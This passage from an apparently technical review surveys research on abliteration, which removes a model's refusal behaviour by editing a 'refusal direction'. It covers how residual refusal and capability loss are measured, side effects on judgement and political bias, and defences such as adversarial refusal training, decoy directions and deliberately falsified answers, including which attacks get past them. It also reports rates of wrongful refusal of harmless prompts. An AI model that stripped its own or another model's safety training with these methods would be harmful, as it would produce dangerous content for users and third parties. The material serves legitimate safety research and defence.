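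Even when a judge is accurate, the software that reads its verdicts can introduce errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which studied a different behaviour, describes a program that searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed the error because they had read some of the responses and knew that some were wrong.

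### Testing on the prompts used for tuning

A search tends to pick edits that happened to do well on its tuning prompts, so comparing tools by their scores on those prompts favours the tool that tried more settings. If every edit had a true refusal rate of 10%, the best of 10 edits would typically show about six refusals on 100 prompts, and the best of 100 edits about three.

Testing on new prompts removes this advantage. In Young's searches, the method that scored best on the tuning prompts also scored best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

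Held-out prompts can still resemble the tuning prompts, because public collections overlap. Of the 972 harmful test prompts, 36 exactly matched prompts in the dataset used for the search, and another eight were close matches. Without these 44, two of the smaller differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant. Prompts from a different source can change the result much more, as they did when Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2.

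### Willingness is not ability

Even a perfect measure of refusal shows only whether a model tries to answer. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and success separately in three coding models from the same family. They asked the models to introduce a known type of security flaw into safe programs, to create training data for software that detects such flaws. Automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the tools flagged. The ranges in the table cover two sets of programs.

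| Model size | Refused, unedited | Refused, edited | Succeeded, unedited | Succeeded, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0–7% | 0–2% | 32–50% | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5–73% | 0% | 22–94% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88–97% |

The largest model could already do the task, but its refusals completely hid this. The smallest model rarely refused before the edit, so removing refusal could do little to improve its success rate. Damage from the edit can't be the main reason that rate was low afterward, since the unedited model did about as badly.

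These results cover one model family, one kind of flaw and 70 programs. Carleo and colleagues also counted refusals by matching phrases, though that matters less here because they checked success separately.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) removed a refusal direction from the activations of three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The average score on legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the rate of unsafe answers to requests outside the permitted work rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

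The unedited models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so answering those could have added at most 0.17 to the score. Removing a random direction reduced refusals just as much and gave a score of 0.47, so even the small gain may have little to do with refusal. Training the models on similar security tasks raised the score to 0.87. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but most of the original shortfall wasn't due to refusal.

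The rise in unsafe answers, from about 3 out of 30 to 14, is uncertain because David and Gervais used only ten out-of-scope requests per model. Their experiment also changed activations while the models ran, and a weight edit might behave differently. According to *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), their later study of models that use tools found large gains in some model families and lower performance in others.

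It's hard to grade answers to harmful requests, because the grader needs expert knowledge and often has no answer key. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and compared the accuracy with that of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

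The accuracy after the jailbreak includes only questions the model answered, so refusals don't lower it. If the original model gets 80% right and the jailbroken one gets 60% right, the tax is 25%.

The tax reached 92% for some jailbreaks and was close to zero for others, with no clear relationship to how often a jailbreak worked. A method can therefore get past nearly every refusal and still produce mostly wrong answers.

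Nikolić and colleagues did not test abliteration, and the largest accuracy losses they found came from attacks that rewrite the question, which abliteration doesn't do. Fine-tuning the models to answer again reduced accuracy only slightly. Abliteration may therefore reduce accuracy less than the worst jailbreaks do. Researchers could measure this directly with the same design by training a model to refuse school maths, abliterating it, and comparing its maths score with the original model's. This would test the model on questions it used to refuse, which ordinary benchmarks don't do.

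### A minimum standard for reporting

Much of this is cheap to do. A report of residual refusal should at least meet these requirements:

- It gives the unedited model's refusal rate on the same prompts, with the same length limit and other settings.
- The test prompts come from more than one source and played no part in finding or choosing the edit. The report states how many there were, because a model that refuses 3% of prompts would still show no refusals in about one in 20 tests of 100 prompts.
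- At least two judges label the responses, and the report includes their instructions and explains how it counts partial refusals. Phrase counts can appear alongside these labels but shouldn't replace them.
- People check some of the labels. Young suggests 100 responses on which the raters disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate among the disagreements is near 10%, 100 of them would estimate it to within about six points.
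- The report gives separate figures for nonsense and for answers that hit the length limit, and includes a test of whether the answers are correct.
- The editor repeats any automated search with at least one more random seed and reports both results.

David and Gervais also set rules for what a researcher may conclude. If refusal falls but success doesn't rise, the researcher can claim only that refusal fell. If removing a random direction works just as well, the researcher can't conclude that the chosen direction represents refusal.

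## What the edits damage besides refusal

A refusal rate doesn't show what else an edit changed. Early tests suggested that the other changes could be large, at least in mathematics.

### The earlier picture

In December 2025, Young compared four tools: Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator. He checked which of 16 models each tool could process. He could compare capability before and after editing for only three tools, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense) and GSM8K (school maths). GSM8K scores changed most. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

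| Model | Unedited score | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gain of 1.51 and most of the losses, but not the loss of 18.81.

Young suggested that refusal and mathematical reasoning might share parts of the network. But ErisForge left Yi's maths almost unchanged, so either an edit can avoid the shared parts or ErisForge removed less refusal. Young reported refusal rates only for Heretic, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

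The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss. Young gave no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. In Abliterlitics' tests, the same rule lowered one edited Gemma 4 model's score by about 20 points. Heretic's edit lowered Yi's scores on the two multiple-choice tests by only about 1.5 points each, so it may have affected how Yi wrote out its answers more than it affected the model's knowledge.

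### Smaller losses in the newer tests

Young's November 2026 study found much less damage. Across the 42 main edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. GSM8K scores changed by between −4.0 and +1.2 points, this time with a scorer that accepted answers in other formats.

Larger models can't be the whole explanation, because no edit to a 4- or 7-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K score by more than 1.8 points. The cap on first-token KL divergence probably helped. Heretic's 2025 edit of Yi had a divergence of about 0.25, so the later limit of 0.1 would have ruled it out.

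The largest losses in the newer study were in programming, which the earlier one didn't test. On MBPP, OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points after ARA, and Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4 after the four-direction map edit. Neither model lost more than 0.8 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths, after any of the four main edits, so checking only school maths would have missed most of this damage.

### Why the first token reveals so little

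The cap on first-token KL rules out some bad edits, but among the edits that passed it, a lower KL didn't mean less damage. Young found a rank correlation of −0.03 between first-token KL and the change in capability across 56 edited models, including the corrected edits and repeated searches.

He also measured teacher-forced divergence. For this, the original model first answers a set of harmless prompts. The edited model then reads each answer one token at a time, and the researcher records the probability it gives to the next token. The divergence is the average of

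log P_original(token) − log P_edited(token)

over all the tokens in the original's answers. Its correlation with the change in capability was −0.48, so models that moved further from their original answers tended to lose more.

Suppose the original model answers a maths question in ten tokens and gives each one a probability of 90%. The edited model assigns the same probabilities as the original for the first token, including every alternative, so the first-token KL is zero. It gives each of the other nine tokens only 80%. The log-probability of each of those nine falls by log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12, so the teacher-forced divergence, averaged over all ten tokens, is about 0.11. The original would write this exact answer about 35% of the time and the edited model about 12%.

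A different answer may be just as good, but in maths and code one wrong number or variable name can spoil everything that follows. A longer answer gives the model more chances to make such a mistake.

In Gemma-4-31B, for example, the corrected edit reduced average capability by 21.4 points and had a first-token KL of 0.061. The MPOA edit reduced it by only about half a point, yet its KL was slightly higher, at 0.069.

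Every model in the correlation had already passed the cap, and excluding the worst edits makes any relationship harder to see, so the near-zero result doesn't show that first-token KL is useless. But the measure also tracked damage poorly in Young's earlier study, which had no such cap. Heretic's edit of DeepSeek had a KL of 0.043 and lost 4.47 points on GSM8K, while its edit of Mistral had a KL of 0.317 and lost 0.15 points.

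Teacher-forced divergence can't replace capability tests either. ARA's edit of Gemma-4-31B had the highest divergence of the 42 main edited models, 0.279, and lowered average capability by 2.2 points. Its edit of OLMo-2-32B had a divergence of only 0.055 but lowered average capability by 4.2 points. The measure counts harmless rewording as heavily as a mistake. The edited model also never continues from its own words during the measurement, so the measure can't detect an answer that goes wrong and doesn't recover.

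### Whether changing less does less damage

The number of weights changed is a poor measure of the damage abliteration does, because even a rank-one edit usually changes every number in a matrix. In the first worked example of a weight edit, removing one direction changed all four entries.

Rank is a more useful measure of how freely an edit can change a matrix. The table shows Young's results averaged over the eight larger models.

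| Edit | Highest possible rank | Harmful prompts still refused | Teacher-forced divergence | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 56.1% | 0.03 | −0.5 points |
| MPOA | 3 | 22.9% | 0.04 | −0.3 points |
| Map, four directions | 6 | 36.7% | 0.03 | −0.4 points |
| ARA | 50 | 13.4% | 0.11 | −1.3 points |

ARA has by far the highest rank and did the most damage, but it also removed the most refusal, and some of the damage may come from removing more refusal. The other three edits did about the same damage despite their different ranks, and MPOA removed more refusal than the map edit with half the rank.

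The two edits of Gemma-4-31B are stronger evidence against a simple rule, and they suggest that what an edit changes matters more than its rank. The MPOA edit and the corrected edit both had a maximum rank of three and targeted the same types of matrix, but one did almost no damage and the other ruined the model's ability to program.

In Abliterlitics' comparisons of modified Gemma 4 models, one version often failed to finish its reasoning, and a trained adapter preserved capability better than some direct edits. Neither result could have been predicted from the number of weights changed.

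The effect on capability also seems to depend heavily on the model. All four edits of OLMo-2-32B lowered its average capability, by 1.1 to 4.2 points, while the four edits of Olmo-3.1-32B each raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

### Whether removing refusal improves reasoning

Small gains like these might seem to support Lai's suggestion that safety training suppresses a model's reasoning and that removing refusal restores it.

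Young's results give the idea little support. After editing, GSM8K scores rose in 17 of the 42 models, fell in 23 and stayed the same in two. The largest gain was 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500. These results are roughly what one would expect if most edits had no effect on school maths and a few did some harm.

The largest average gain, 0.9 points, came from Jacobian-space ablation of Qwen2.5-7B. After this edit, the model still refused 52.6% of harmful prompts, a higher rate than after any of its other edits. If removing refusal improved reasoning, edits that removed more refusal should usually have helped more.

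Olmo-3.1-32B looks more promising because its HumanEval programming score rose by 1.2 to 4.9 points after each of the four edits, but these gains are much weaker evidence than four independent experiments would be. Young compared all four with the same score from the unedited model, so if that model happened to do badly on a few of the 164 problems, all four edits would appear to improve it.

The gain of 1.51 points in Young's earlier study could be due to chance. The gains that Abliterlitics found in modified Gemma 4 models may come from shorter reasoning under strict scoring.

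A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, except that one copy would see refusals where the other saw ordinary harmless exchanges. If learning to refuse suppresses reasoning, the copy trained on refusals should score lower on reasoning tests, and abliterating that copy should recover some of the difference.

The researchers would also need to make edits along random directions that change the model's answers by a similar amount. If those edits raised the scores just as much, refusal would have nothing to do with the gain. To keep formatting and luck from affecting the scores, they should accept any answer format, let the model write enough to finish its answer, and run each model several times. They should also test the models with step-by-step reasoning modes on, because Young tested all of his with them off.

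### Fewer wrongful refusals

Some side effects are improvements. Young gave every model 350 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Of the 42 main edited models, 41 refused significantly fewer of these prompts than their originals. The exception was the failed plain edit of Gemma-4-31B.

Young measured teacher-forced divergence on the same 350 prompts, so not all of the divergence is damage. Where the original model wrongly refused, an edited model that answers the question diverges from it and gets a worse score. The effect is probably small, since refusals tend to be short and the measure averages over tokens.

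### Different decisions on a task without refusals

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła looked for changes in judgement rather than ability. Four models predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over the following week. Two were the original Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and two were abliterated versions of these, both from the same publisher. Each model made five predictions per stock in each of 18 weeks, for 21,600 decisions. Both versions in each pair read identical briefings, and no model refused.

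The abliterated models predicted a rise in stock prices more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 points in the Qwen pair. The mostly rising market during the test can't explain this gap, because both models in each pair received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the abliterated Qwen model and fell by only 0.008 in the abliterated Gemma model. However, the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own decision.

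These changes did not make the models better investors. The abliterated Gemma did better than the original when the market rose and worse when it fell, as expected of a model that simply bets on rises more often.

Fafuła checked the prompt templates and found that an outdated one had garbled the abliterated Gemma's instructions, so he discarded that run and collected all its decisions again. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because the output format was valid and the level of detail in the answers was mostly unchanged.

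However, the experiment had no control edit, so the effect may not be specific to refusal. Removing some other direction might also have made the models more optimistic. The models' publisher hasn't fully disclosed its method, so the edits may have included other changes. The results also come from one task, in Polish, with the model playing a research director. They show that these two abliterated models make different decisions from their originals, but not that abliteration makes models optimistic in general.

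### Bias that the edit leaves behind

People sometimes choose an abliterated model because they expect it to be free of political censorship. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested this by asking two models and their abliterated versions to judge 22 pairs of statements, most of them about Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. In most pairs, one statement matched the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other that of the People's Republic of China (PRC).

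The score for each pair is

P(yes to the Taiwan-side statement) − P(yes to the PRC-side statement),

so +1 means full agreement with the first side and −1 full agreement with the second. Ko presented every statement in English and in both Traditional and Simplified Chinese characters. The two Chinese versions had the same wording.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt had an average score of +0.58 in Traditional characters and +0.05 in Simplified. For the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC, it gave "yes" a 6% probability in Traditional characters and 91% in Simplified. Abliteration changed its average scores by at most 0.06. Ko found that web pages in Simplified characters used PRC terms about Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional characters, so the difference between scripts probably comes from the training data.

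The edit did make Bolt more likely to answer yes to statements on both sides. The score does not capture this change. If a model answers yes to the two statements with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and an edit raises both by 0.1, the score stays at 0.5. Fafuła noted that the optimism in his experiment might also reflect a general shift towards agreement or positivity, so the two results could have a common cause, though neither study tested this.

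Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed more. Abliteration removed all its refusals to discuss 1989 and moved its scores towards the Taiwan side by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model still affirmed in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the PRC. The two models differed in both developer and kind of edit, so Ko's results can't show why one changed more than the other.

Both results fit with abliteration, since removing a refusal direction can stop a model from declining a question but gives it no new information about the answer. Instructions had a much larger effect here than the edit did. A four-sentence system prompt raised the abliterated Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97.

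## Whether defences built around the refusal direction hold

Nearly all the models discussed so far had ordinary safety training, with nothing added to resist abliteration. Several groups have tried to build models that resist it, either by making refusal harder to remove or by making the abliterated model less useful.

These defences are only useful if developers apply them before a model's first release, because anyone who can download an undefended version can edit that one instead. The researchers tested them on models that were already public, so the results suggest how well a future release might resist such editing.

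### Training refusal to survive the edit

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while they remove the refusal direction from its activations. If they do this with probability p, the loss is

L = −p log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful prompt) − log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt),

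averaged over the training examples. To reduce the first term, the model has to learn to refuse using information outside that direction. Training also moves the direction, so Yu and colleagues measure it again every four steps.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measure the refusal direction once and remove it from a random selection of about a quarter of the activations at a time. They select each layer, and then each token within the selected layers, with a probability of one half. They also train the model to return to a refusal after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

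The table gives attack success rates after ablation. The middle column is a control, in which the researchers trained the model on refusals without removing the direction.

| Study and model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Yu, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Yu, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Xie, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
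| Xie, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Xie, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training explains only part of the improvement, so removing the direction during training also helps. But the benefit depends heavily on how this is done. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do, they found the recomputed directions unstable, and ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3. Lowering both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.3 left the model almost as vulnerable as ordinary refusal training did.

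Yu and colleagues report little effect on ordinary use. Scores on MMLU changed by less than a point, and the defended Llama answered 97.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Xie and colleagues' Llama scored three points lower on school maths, and its score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. It also refused 29% of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, but Xie and colleagues give no figure for the original model.

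Both groups tested attacks that edit activations, not weights. Yu and colleagues' attack set the refusal component to its level on harmless prompts, like the affine edit described earlier. On Llama 3, Xie and colleagues also tried directions found by three other methods, including two based on the refusal-cone work. None of these attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

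Most refusals are short and begin similarly, which may concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. Labunets's later finding that varied refusal openings weaken abliteration is consistent with their reasoning.

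They abliterated each model with the single direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of responses coherent.

| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after abliteration, undefended | 20.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Refusal after abliteration, defended | 92.7% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| MMLU, original | 47.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| MMLU, defended | 46.4 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
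| MMLU, defended then abliterated | 41.8 | 64.5 | 54.4 |

The defended models lose little general knowledge, though users would have to read longer refusals. Abliteration also damaged these models more than undefended ones, which might deter some people from trying it.

The refusal figures may be too favourable, though. The judge labelled responses safe or unsafe, and Abu Shairah and colleagues counted safe responses as refusals. An edited model that gave the harmless overview and then stopped would count as refusing. The researchers also didn't train a control model on short refusals to the same prompts, so the extra refusal training could explain some of the improvement.

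They suggest that the defence works because harmful and harmless prompts stay further apart inside the model after abliteration, but their measurements don't fit this well. After abliteration, the two groups' average activations were 83.3 units apart in the undefended Llama, which mostly complied, and 61.0 in the defended one, which mostly refused.

### Hiding the direction

Two other defences try to mislead the measurement of the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal direction in a matrix's output with a random vector, the alias. For one refusal direction r and alias z, the edit is

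W′ = W + (z − r) rᵀW.

The matrix now writes z in the same amount that it previously wrote r. If r is (0, 1) and z is (0.1, −0.2), an output of (2, 3) becomes (2.3, −0.6). Truong then adjusts the later matrices so that they respond to the new stream roughly as they did to the old one. The alias must still carry the refusal signal, or the model would stop refusing.

Truong tested the defence only against plain abliteration, remeasuring the refusal direction after applying the defence. He reports a score that rises with refusal, not a percentage. On Llama 3 8B, abliteration lowered the score from 10.03 to 5.69 without the defence and from 10.24 to 7.85 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.12 to −16.01 without the defence and from 7.20 to −1.31 with it. These scores don't show how many harmful requests the abliterated models answered, and the paper's harmful-answer rates seem to come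 from models before abliteration.

The cost was small on Llama but large on Gemma, whose accuracy on school maths fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction in place and add a larger signal next to it. They reuse a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the stream. If c is the component of a neuron's input along the refusal direction, the neuron writes

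s · c · silu(βc) · u,

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, and s and β set the strength. The function silu is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Doubling a large positive c therefore roughly quadruples the decoy, so harmful prompts produce far more of it than harmless ones.

Suppose the first coordinate carries refusal and the second carries the decoy. Without the defence, the harmful mean is (3, 0) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). The decoy moves the harmful mean to (3, 30), so the difference-in-means direction points almost entirely along the decoy. Ablating that direction from an activation of (3, 0) leaves about (2.97, −0.30), so the refusal component is almost unchanged.

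Ablating the measured direction from (3, 30) leaves (0, 0), which removes the refusal signal too. The decoy protects refusal only in activations where the ratio of the two signals differs from the average. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong decoy keeps the measured direction nearly perpendicular to refusal, but this doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Their experimental results are better evidence of whether it does.

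Across six model families, plain ablation succeeded 66.5% to 90.7% of the time without the defence and at most 8.0% of the time with it. Muhamed and colleagues had optimised the decoys against a simulated attack. On Llama 3 8B, ablation succeeded 1.8% of the time against the optimised decoys and 72.3% of the time against random perpendicular ones.

They also tested Heretic on Llama 3 8B, taking the most successful of 200 trials. The defence reduced Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18.0%. The defended Llama scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU and answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%.

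### Letting the edit succeed but falsifying the answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that someone will manage to remove refusal, so he trains the model to give fluent but false answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests once refusal is gone. During training, he simulates abliteration and rewards false answers under it, while separate losses keep the unedited model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally.

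Training can make a behaviour appear mainly after abliteration. In a controlled experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase under simulated abliteration. The model then produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. A model trained on the phrase without the simulation produced it in 78.31% of responses before abliteration and 0.14% afterwards.

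He tried the full defence on eight models, measuring new refusal directions on each defended version. Seven met his targets. In those seven, a judge model found that 51% to 90% of answers contained an error that would make the procedure fail, compared with 2% to 45% for edited models without the defence. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, missed the targets, with such errors in only 20% of its answers.

To meet the targets, a model could lose at most two points on school maths and become only slightly less helpful on harmless requests. For two of the seven, the uncertainty in the helpfulness measurement extends past the limit.

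An answer with a fatal error can still be dangerous, since a wrong chemical procedure can injure someone. Some attackers could also recover correct information despite the errors. In Russinovich's strongest test without outside knowledge, attackers could assemble a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence may therefore make answers less trustworthy without keeping the information secret.

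### Starting with the pretraining data

Developers can also change what a model learns before they teach it to refuse. The small model in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* resisted abliteration best when its pretraining combined every safety measure.

Filtering unsafe text out of the training data could help in a way that refusal rates don't measure. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals won't give it that ability. But Russinovich points out that filtering can't protect a model that is already trained.

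### Edits that use no direction

Aliases and decoys interfere with how an editor finds the refusal direction, but ARA fits harmful outputs to harmless ones without finding a direction. In the decoy example, its objective would push harmful outputs from (3, 30) towards (0, 0), which would reduce the refusal signal and the decoy together without having to distinguish them. Young similarly warns that defences built around finding a direction may lose value if removing refusal no longer requires one.

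ARA might still struggle with a decoy. The squared distance between (3, 30) and (0, 0) is 909, of which the decoy accounts for 900. An edit with limited rank could remove most of that distance by removing decoys and leave some refusal behind. The defences that train refusal to survive ablation could also hold if they teach the model to refuse in ways that changes to the edited matrices don't affect.

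Nobody seems to have tested this for the defences described here. Young's study of ARA didn't include defended models. Muhamed and colleagues used Heretic's directional edit, so their results don't answer the question either.

In the closest test, Russinovich removed refusal from the defended Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, which uses no refusal direction and doesn't reward correct answers. On requests not used in training the defence, 53% to 63% of the answers still had fatal errors, down from 90% after abliteration. Undefended models given the same training had error rates of about 7% to 8%. The defence can therefore partly hold against a method that uses no refusal direction, but reinforcement learning changes a model differently from ARA, and the test covered only one model.

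### What a convincing evaluation would include

Some of these defences, including decoy directions, did well against plain ablation but largely failed under stronger testing by Muhamed and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore report the strongest attack they can find, not the average one. If ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. A single success is enough, because whoever modified the model can publish it for everyone to download.

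The attacks should include edits with one direction, edits with several directions, and ARA, each tuned on the defended model by someone who knows how the defence works. The evaluation should also include further fine-tuning, unless the researchers say plainly that their defence doesn't cover it. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, lists the attacks used to test each earlier defence in its original paper. Running the same attacks on every defence would make the results much easier to compare.

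An attack also has to work on the undefended model, or its failure on the defended one is weak evidence that the defence works. Russinovich decided in advance that an attack qualified only if the edited model refused at most 20% of test requests, gave unusable text at most 25% of the time, and provided genuinely harmful answers. If an attack didn't qualify, he looked for a stronger one instead of crediting the defence. Researchers who want to preserve refusal can't apply the refusal limit to their defended model, but they can apply all three rules to the original.

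To find out what causes an improvement, researchers need a control model that receives the same extra training without the defence. They should measure correct answers as well as refusals, and report how well the original, control and defended models perform in ordinary use.

Other groups should then repeat the tests. Muhamed and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with Yu and colleagues' defence answered 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 97.6% in the original paper. On Mistral 7B, plain ablation succeeded 57.6% of the time against their version of the defence and 21.1% against the original. The two groups used different prompts and possibly different training settings, but a developer deciding whether to adopt the defence would need to know why the results differ.
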